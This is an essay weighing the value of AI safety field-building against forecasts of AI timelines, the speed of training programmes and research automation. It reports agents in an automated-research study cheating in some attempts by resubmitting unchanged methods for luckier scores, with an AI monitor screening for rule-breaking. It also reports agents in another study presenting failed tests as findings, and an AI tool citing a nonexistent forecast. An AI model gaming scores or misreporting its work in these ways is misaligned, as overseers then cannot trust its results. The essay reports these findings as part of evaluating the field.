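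Ord's advice assumed plenty of time. He took his dates from a survey in which experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the leading AI researchers gave even odds by 2050. He recommended more effort on growth for the next decade, which ended in 2024, and more on specific research after that.

Compounding also takes time. The field's technical staff has been growing by about 25% a year. If all of that growth came from members recruiting others, one additional member would become 1.25 people after one year, about three after five years and about 87 after 20. Ord's hundredfold return would take nearly 21 years. A donor who expects powerful AI within five years should therefore count mostly the work that recruits do themselves.

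### How many working years are left

Suppose someone joins a programme in January 2027 and starts doing useful work a year later. How much time she has depends on which forecast is right, and the forecasts are for different events.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, gives the earliest date. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

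In July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus listed dates for two relevant milestones. One was "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of fairly modest tests. The other was the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests, including a physical one. A system could fail the physical test and still automate research.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked them about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

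| Forecast | Event | Date | Her working time before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | None |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Almost 8 months |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | 4 years 9 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 | 19 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 | 22 years |

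The institute's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Neither Metaculus's July dates nor the institute's reflect the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. In early November, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI systems caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check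 the estimate that the 2027 forecast relies on. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the date has moved closer but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless someone slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

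These forecasts change faster than anyone can build a training programme. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had just moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This easier milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. In earlier years he had moved his dates later.

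Ord now recommends planning for a wide range of dates. His *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. For example, a book might need five years to have an effect. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

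The same reasoning gives a value for t. Suppose the recruit would have ten useful years if nothing cut them short. Her t is 0 if powerful AI arrives at the start of 2028, 0.48 if it arrives in October 2032, and 1 if it arrives in 2050. A donor who gives those dates probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% should use the average, 0.39. One who gives them 90%, 8% and 2% should use 0.06. The case for training people is therefore only slightly weaker if a very early date is possible, but loses most of its strength if that date is nearly certain.

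This assumes that every year of work is equally valuable, which is unlikely. Ord originally argued that people know best what to work on in the last months before the danger. He also points out that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours doing it early. Some useful work would continue even after a company no longer needed human researchers, since governments would still have to decide what to allow. The date can also change. If people in the field helped to win a one-year pause, the recruit who would have arrived too late would get a year to work.

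### How long each kind of programme takes

A commenter asked Bergal whether short timelines weaken the argument for field-building. She replied that they weaken it only somewhat, mainly for work with school pupils. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she says that many of the people she has seen, including some university students, were doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. Another commenter said this sometimes happens even with school pupils.

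Her evidence is what she has seen as a grantmaker. She gives no count and does not define useful work. Some of her hand-picked career stories support her. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient, went to a workshop in California in 2022 expecting to stay three days. He stayed six weeks, taught at a machine-learning bootcamp after three weeks of preparation, and then became an intern at Redwood. But he had already learned practical machine learning at university.

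Other people took longer, depending on when you start counting. Someone gave Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, but he did not begin AI safety research until seven years later, in 2022. He joined MATS in 2023, and the fellowship had an effect within months. Nanda got a job at Anthropic about four years after he went to a summer programme for gifted teenagers at 17 or 18. He describes the first of his internships in between as "kind of useless" in terms of impact.

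Fellowships therefore seem to work quickly partly because slower influences have already prepared their applicants. A donor who stopped paying for university groups and introductory material might see no effect on the fellowships for a year or two, and then find that they had fewer good applicants. The donor would lose nothing if powerful AI arrived before then.

Mid-career recruits could be the quickest to contribute or among the slowest, depending on how much retraining they need. An experienced manager can be useful within weeks to an organisation that lacks managers, while a doctor who wants to study neural networks may need years of training. One commenter on Bergal's post knows two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk, but does not say how long the change took. Ord lists a major career change, along with training promising students, among the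 projects that produce results only after some years.

The table below is based on an assumed delay for each type of programme, counted from January 2027. The three arrival dates and the assumption of ten useful years are the same as before. The hasty donor gives the dates probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the patient donor gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Programme | Assumed delay | Hasty donor's t | Patient donor's t |
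|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-career recruitment for a familiar job | 6 months | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Research fellowship | 1 year | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| University group | 3 years | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| School outreach | 6 years | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The differences are smaller than one might expect from the arguments about timelines. Even for the hasty donor, school outreach has about half the t of a fellowship, so it would be the better choice if it cost less than half as much to add an equally good worker. But all of its value comes from the 20% chance that powerful AI arrives late, so it would be a mistake to teach pupils today's techniques in detail. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years ago, and expects the leading companies and governments to change as well.

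A programme can also help people who would have joined the field anyway to contribute sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient, thinks he would probably have entered the field regardless, but says a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. Kidd claims the same kind of benefit for MATS.

Programmes could measure the delays instead of assuming them by recording when participants first encountered the field, when they began full-time work, and when someone else first used something they had produced. The third date matters most, because people may start a job quickly but still take a long time to do anything useful.

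### Whether AI systems will do the research instead

A recruit who arrives before powerful AI can still be too late if AI systems already do her job better than she can. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed in March 2026 that half of the people who enter AI safety in the next year will "forever lag" behind the best AI systems at research, and so would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

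If the guess is right, the field loses much less than half of the newcomers' research. Suppose again that one newcomer in ten produces work worth 10 and the others produce work worth 1 each. If five of the weaker ones become redundant, the field loses about a quarter of the total. Habryka doubted the guess anyway, because the field attracts very able people who use AI to improve their own work and do not need five years of experience to contribute. The commenter agreed that five years of experience is not necessary, but expected AI agents to soon replace people who know little about AI safety, even as managers of other agents.

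Two studies from the summer of 2026 give some idea of what agents can already do. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, described a system at Anthropic that looks for ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. They tried it on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each failure it works as follows:

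1. People choose three to five benchmarks that measure the failure.
2. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research. Each proposes a training method and writes it up.
3. A separate AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the result. The program disqualifies a method that makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
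5. The agents see one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

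Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could learn from their results and try again, while the humans could not. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy attempts, which biases it upwards. There were only about four human ideas for each failure, and this difference in number could almost explain the outcome by itself. If every attempt, human or AI, had the same chance of being the best, the agents would win on any one failure 97% of the time and on all seven about 80% of the time. The result therefore does not show that the agents' ideas are individually better than the researchers'. But the ability to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, and an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, before the cost of training the models, while Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour.

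In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on running AI models and further credits for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

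They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had begun with ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of the money for AI models unspent.

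The main runs in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results comes mostly from the tasks. Chen's agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord said the prospects for AI improving itself depend largely on whether steady improvement of a score, which current models may manage, matters more than rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

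Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading. AI as Normal Technology, some of the researchers' newsletter, acknowledges that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could influence their work. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but companies have released stronger models since. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing. That test also used tasks with checkable answers, so it does not settle whether newer models would do better on Kirgis's questions.

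### Whom to train now

These results can support the view that automation makes most new researchers redundant. The agents already do the engineering that occupies many junior researchers in their first year, and a busy supervisor may prefer them to a junior who needs her time. Even experienced people may not help the agents much. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction, the two groups did about equally well. A donor persuaded by this would stop expanding junior research fellowships and instead fund people who can be useful within months, computing for established researchers, and jobs such as negotiating with governments, where officials want to deal with a person.

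Alternatively, automation may make people who can direct and check the agents more valuable. Suppose agents do 80% of a research project a hundred times faster than before, while the other 20% still needs a person. The project then goes only about five times faster, and the human part takes up 96% of the time. Adding one more person who can do that part helps almost as much as adding a whole team did before.

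Both studies include plenty of such work. People had already set the direction for Chen's agents by choosing the failures and the benchmarks, so even the 30 runs without a human idea had some human guidance. Agents like these have nothing to improve when a failure is new and nobody has built a test for it. They also need watching, because Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In Kirgis's study, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, but listed them among so many minor complaints that the agents gave the fatal ones no special weight.

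The evidence currently fits this second view better, but the view may not stay true long enough to help someone who starts training in 2027. People usually learn to judge research by running experiments themselves and seeing why they fail. If agents take over the experiments, newcomers may lose the practice they need to become good supervisors, and a year may be too short to learn judgement in any other way. This favours people who already developed that judgement in another science, engineering or government, and who mainly need to learn about AI risk.

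On either view, it makes little sense to train many more people just to improve scores on established benchmarks. A fellowship could instead give each fellow a team of agents and a question that has no score, and assess her on which of the agents' results she rejects and why. The organisers could plant a few faulty results to see whether she catches them.

They could also extend Kirgis's method to test whether the fellows add anything. An agent working alone and a fellow directing agents would each write a paper on the same unpublished question with the same budget, and the original authors would grade both papers without knowing which was which. If the fellows' papers were no better over a dozen or so questions, the programme would be training people for work that agents can do without them.

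## Combining the estimates and comparing the alternatives

Nobody has reliably measured any of the terms in V = N × (c × a × s × r × t − h), but invented values can still show which disagreements would change a decision. If one unit of value is a whole career of relevant work that is used by the people who build or govern AI, then r equals 1 by definition.

| Term | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
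| c, chance that a participant adds a worker | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a, share of added workers the field can use | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| s, chance that somebody uses the work | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| t, share that comes in time | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Benefit per participant | 0.021 | 0.18 |

With 100 participants, the sceptic expects 2.1 units and the optimist 18. MATS's ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities suggests that one participant in nine goes into capabilities research. The total then depends on how much harm each of those careers does:

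| Harm of one capabilities career | h | Sceptic's total for 100 participants | Optimist's total for 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 units | 0.001 | 2.0 | 17.9 |
| 0.1 units | 0.011 | 1.0 | 16.9 |
| 1 unit | 0.11 | −9.0 | 6.9 |

Of the three harms, only the largest makes the sceptic's total negative, and none makes the optimist's total negative. The sceptic should oppose the programme if a capabilities career does more than about 0.19 units of harm, and the optimist should oppose it if the harm is more than 1.62 units.

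Doubts about the direction of research raise the figures in the harm column, because harm is measured in units of safety work that gets used. If that work turns out to be worth a quarter of what people hoped, the same capabilities career does four times as many units of harm.

This sceptic's estimates are also fairly generous. Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp turns 5–10% of its participants into researchers, and a could be below 0.4 for research fellowships as a group. If c is 0.05, a is 0.4, labs use four projects in 100, and t is the hasty donor's 0.39, the benefit is about 0.0003 per participant, so it takes about 3,200 participants to produce one unit of benefit. Even the smallest harm in the table outweighs that. Someone who accepts all four low values needs good evidence that the programme sends almost nobody into capabilities research.

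### What the averages hide

The terms tend to rise and fall together. If powerful AI comes late, recruits have more working years, the field has longer to create jobs for them, and labs have longer to adopt their results. Suppose that c is 0.4 and that early and late arrival are equally likely. In the early case a, s and t are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and in the late case they are 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the average values gives 0.058 per participant, but calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives 0.099. Nearly all of that comes from the late case, so a donor who holds these beliefs should choose programmes that do well if powerful AI comes late.

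A few people may also account for most of the value. The sceptic's 2.1 units per 100 participants could come entirely from one participant in 1,000 whose work is worth 21 units. A cohort of 100 would then have a 90% chance of producing nothing, and a funder who judged the programme by one or two cohorts would probably close it.

Harm can be just as concentrated in a few organisations. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd had other organisations in mind, such as METR and Redwood. He knew of only two start-ups with roots in AI safety that sell training data or environments for AI models, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. This count is reassuring only if the organisations matter about equally, but one very successful capabilities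 company could outweigh dozens of small non-profits.

The one-in-nine figure, however, includes people who would have done capabilities research anyway and leaves out those whom the programme draws away from it. If ten of the 30 workers whom the sceptic's programme adds to the field would otherwise have gone into capabilities research and done one unit of harm each, the programme prevents ten units of harm, and its total rises from −9 to +1.

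### Published estimates

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, published a model of student programmes in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work, done now, by an average machine learning research scientist at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which is making models resist inputs designed to fool them. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's counts a tenth as much as a research scientist's.

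The simplest version of the model assumes ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and anyone who becomes one spends 58 years working on robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 expected research years. The full model adds the odds of entering a doctoral programme and getting a research job, differences in ability and topic, and the chance of leaving AI. It also discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so work done ten years from now counts for about a tenth as much as work done now.

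| Use of the money | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
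| Paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist produces 84 research years in a single year because, in the model, she is ten times as able as the average and her topic is ten times as relevant as robustness. If she were only five times as able, she would produce about 84 research years per $1 million, well below the student group, so the ranking of student groups against direct research depends on a single guess about who would be hired. A reader who looked through the published code found every ability setting equal to one and asked where the tenfold figure came from.

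CAIS describes most of the inputs as "first-pass guesses", and had not discussed the Atlas inputs with Atlas's main organisers. Switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. The model counts what participants would have done without the programme, which is the first half of c, and the discount partly accounts for t. The model includes the chance of getting a research job, but not whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled it. It leaves out s, because it counts research whether or not anyone uses it. It also leaves out h, so a participant who goes into capabilities research counts as zero instead of a loss.

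A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, who was choosing between AI safety and earning money to donate, tried to put a value on one career. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) uses these main inputs:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of the field's total research cuts that risk by 5%.
- A graduate of 2029 has 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence arrives, which are worth 1.7 years of an average researcher's output, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.
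- There is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job.
- About 90 billion present and future people are at stake, after allowing for other ways in which humanity might die out.

The result was equivalent to giving $13.6 million to the charities GiveWell recommends, at about $4,000 per life saved. To do as much good by donating, the student would have to give an average of $5.1 million a year.

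In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group the post cited as its source, pointed out that the group's real estimate of the risk was 25%. Using that figure would multiply the post's answer by about 33 if nothing else changed. The post had also cited a January 2026 forecast that does not exist. The student had used an AI model to find sources and admitted that other numbers were probably wrong too. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

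The correction makes the case for a career in AI safety look stronger, but the model's weakest input is the 5% per doubling. This figure is a guess that replaces both s and r, and it comes from a commenter's suggestion of 5–10% on an older post. The model also seems to give the newcomer an equal share of the whole field's effect, although with diminishing returns the latest researcher adds less than the average one. Of the other links, it accounts for replacement and time but assumes that the field can use the graduate.

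One commenter thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. He believes much of it already has, by making AI easier to sell. In reply, the student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by as much. That lowers the estimate by only a fifth. The expected value would fall to zero only if harm were as likely as benefit, or much larger when it happened. The commenter cared less about adjusting the model, and advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain why past work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

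*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how widely the results of such models can vary. Its middle estimate is five minutes of work for each life saved. Its low estimate is a year of work per life, slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to an effective charity. The low case assumes that 10,000 researchers, working for 20 years, have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%. The middle case assumes that 2,500 researchers, working for five years, have a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%. Neither case rests on evidence that would rule out the other.

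Comparisons with GiveWell also give little help in choosing between programmes. If a career is worth $13.6 million and AI Safety Camp adds a researcher for $60,000 to $150,000, the camp returns 90 to 230 times its cost, and so would almost anything else that added researchers. A donor needs to know whether funding the camp does more good than paying an existing researcher or a campaigner.

### When growing a field beats working in it

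Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, offers a way to compare growth with direct work that does not require a value for either. It treats a new recruit as someone who makes the whole movement reach each size slightly sooner:

Benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

If a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000, then recruiting ten extra members puts it one day ahead of schedule. Being a day ahead eventually adds 90,000 person-days of work, or about 250 years, so each extra member adds about 25 years. If the movement will stop at 20,000, each adds only about two and a half years. Growth is therefore most valuable when a movement is young and has a long way to go, and direct work is most valuable once most of the growth is over.

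Powerful AI may arrive before the AI safety field reaches the size it otherwise would. A rough adjustment is to replace that eventual size with the field's size when powerful AI arrives. A field of 3,000 people that grows by 25% a year adds 750 in the first year, so one recruit puts it 1/750 of a year ahead. If powerful AI arrives in ten years, the field will have about 28,000 people, 25,000 more than at the start, and the recruit will have added about 33 years of work. If it arrives in five, the field will have about 9,200 people, 6,200 more than at the start, and she will have added about eight years of work, including five of her own.

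Even these figures are based on the assumption that the field's members cause its growth. Cotton-Barratt warns that an extra recruit matters much less in the long run if people join because of a new technology or political events. Language models and the Hugging Face attack are causes of this kind. The estimated value of outreach that moves people through only one stage of the process should also be divided by up to ten. A fellowship that turns interested students into researchers, for example, does little to attract new students to replace them.

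In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement may add much less than double the value. The best community for some problems might contain nearly everyone who is very well placed to contribute and few others. Such a community suits a field with heavy-tailed talent better than the ten- to hundredfold growth Kidd hopes for.

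In 2015 he made an exception for existential risk. Effective ways to fight poverty already existed, so attention to them could grow without more direct work. Existential risk lacked credible projects, and the best way to attract people was to do work that clearly helped. That advice applies less now that AI safety has plenty of visible research, but it still applies to parts of the field with little to show newcomers, such as ways to verify a slowdown.

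### Whether safety researchers should change jobs

Bergal's claim that many new hires at safety organisations would do more good in field-building is easier to test than it looks. The value of used work, the chance that somebody uses it and the share that comes in time affect a hire's own research and her recruits' research alike, so s, r and t largely cancel out. That leaves the number of people she helps to train, multiplied by c and a.

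Suppose a programme with ten staff trains 100 people a year, or ten per employee. On the sceptic's values, each employee adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 usable careers a year. On the optimist's values, each adds four. A researcher who moves to the programme would make up for her own lost career within eight months, or three if the optimist is right. With the harsher values of 0.05 and 0.4, she would add one usable career every five years.

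Three things could change the answer. If she is ten times as productive as the typical recruit, the programme needs nearly seven years to make up for her absence on the sceptic's values, and 50 on the harsher ones. Harm counts only against the programme, and if a capabilities career does one unit of harm, the programme never makes up for her absence on the sceptic's values. The third consideration favours the programme, because her old employer can hire someone else. If the runner-up is 70% as good, her departure loses only 0.3 of a career, and the programme makes up for that in 18 months even on the harsher values, as long as it could not have found someone equally good. So the claim depends mostly on c, on a and on who else would take each job, and hardly at all on whether alignment research works.

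The comments Bergal prints in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* partly support her. Shlegeris saw MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more safety research done. He found it unclear which was better, but thought MATS was at least competitive, and said a rule of thumb against joining it early had turned out badly wrong. His praise is some evidence for MATS because he runs the research organisation in the comparison. But Redwood also benefits from MATS, because Adam Kaufman, who works there, came through the fellowship. And the success of one early programme is weak evidence about the next one, which will start in a more crowded field.

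Greenblatt suggests that people in direct work spend more of their time on capacity-building, which would avoid much of this uncertainty. A researcher who mentors one day a week keeps most of her research time and stays good enough at research to be worth learning from. Habryka thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher, or even tries to do the kind of work it teaches. Moving researchers onto the staff would help at first, but after a few years away from research they would have the same weakness. A side project can also grow into a large programme, as MATS did after full-time Stanford students started it.

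80,000 Hours finds that people move from direct work into field-building more easily than they move back. Someone who is unsure can therefore start in research, run a workshop or mentor a few fellows, and change jobs if that goes well. The case for moving at once is strongest for someone who could start something that would not otherwise exist, because one more employee at an existing programme may add few participants if mentors or stipends already limit its size.

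### Campaigning for a slowdown and writing for the public

A donor could also spend the money on advocacy. Suppose $10 million could fund either 200 fellows at $50,000 each or a campaign that raises the chance of a one-year pause by one percentage point. If the pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by two points, the campaign lowers the risk by an expected 0.02 points. If each capabilities career does 0.1 units of harm, the fellowship produces two units, or careers of used work, on the sceptic's estimates and 34 on the optimist's. For the fellowship to match the campaign, 1,000 units would have to lower the risk by ten points on the sceptic's estimates, but by only 0.6 points on the optimist's. The sceptic should probably fund the campaign, and the optimist should probably fund the fellowship.

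This result depends on the one-point chance, which is a guess, like all the other figures. If the chance were a tenth of a point, the sceptic's 1,000 careers would have to lower the risk by only one point. A campaigner can improve on the guess by identifying which officials would have to agree, what they think now, and what would change their minds.

Campaigns can also create opponents. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that is on course to reach a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people at once but puts off 1% of potential members. Twenty years after the movement stops growing, the stunt has prevented more than twice as much work as it added. A field with only five years left would avoid most of that loss, but it would still need votes from people it had offended. 80,000 Hours reports that some critics think the field has already slowed political coordination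 by linking AI safety with liberal politics.

Writing and video can reach far more people for the same money, but the results vary enormously. In the survey of career influences in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 37 people named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and 38 named the effective altruism conferences. Writers whom nobody remembered do not appear in the survey, and Bergal warns that most people who produce such content should not expect to reach many readers. She finds that events and courses can do a lot of good even if they are not exceptional. A funder can back many writers cheaply and give more to the few who find an audience, but a person choosing a career can make only one attempt at a time.

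### What recruits would otherwise have done

People who join AI safety may leave other valuable work. On the sceptic's values, the 30 workers a programme adds for every 100 participants produce 2.1 units in total, or 0.07 each. If each would otherwise have done more than 0.07 units of good, for instance in pandemic prevention, the programme has made the world worse off even before counting its harm. On the optimist's values, the threshold is 0.36 units. A fellowship that recruits from finance or advertising easily passes this test, but one that recruits experienced public-health officials may not.

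*How much does work in AI safety help the world* proposes a much lower bar. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, so anyone whose career has much less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference can probably find a better use for their share of influence over the future. The Pennsylvania student's figures easily clear that bar. At $4,000 a life, $13.6 million saves 3,400 lives out of 90 billion, which is equivalent to a one-in-26-million chance of saving them all. But the bar is an average over everyone alive, including infants and subsistence farmers, and someone with a realistic chance of a job at METR has much better alternatives than the average person.

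The student thought the same calculator could compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and would act only if the estimates differed by at least a factor of five. That is a sensible minimum, but it is still small for models whose answers can change by a factor of a thousand depending on the inputs.

An unsuccessful attempt to change careers uses resources that could have done good elsewhere. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that someone who stops donating to take a sabbatical and look for safety work is very likely to do less good overall. If their prospects are uncertain, donating the money set aside for the sabbatical would do good more reliably. Programmes influence such decisions whenever they reject someone. Kairos has tried to word its rejection emails so that people whose strengths lie elsewhere consider other options, without discouraging good candidates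 who might read too much into one rejection. It could also tell rejected applicants what share of past applicants with similar scores later found paid work in the field.
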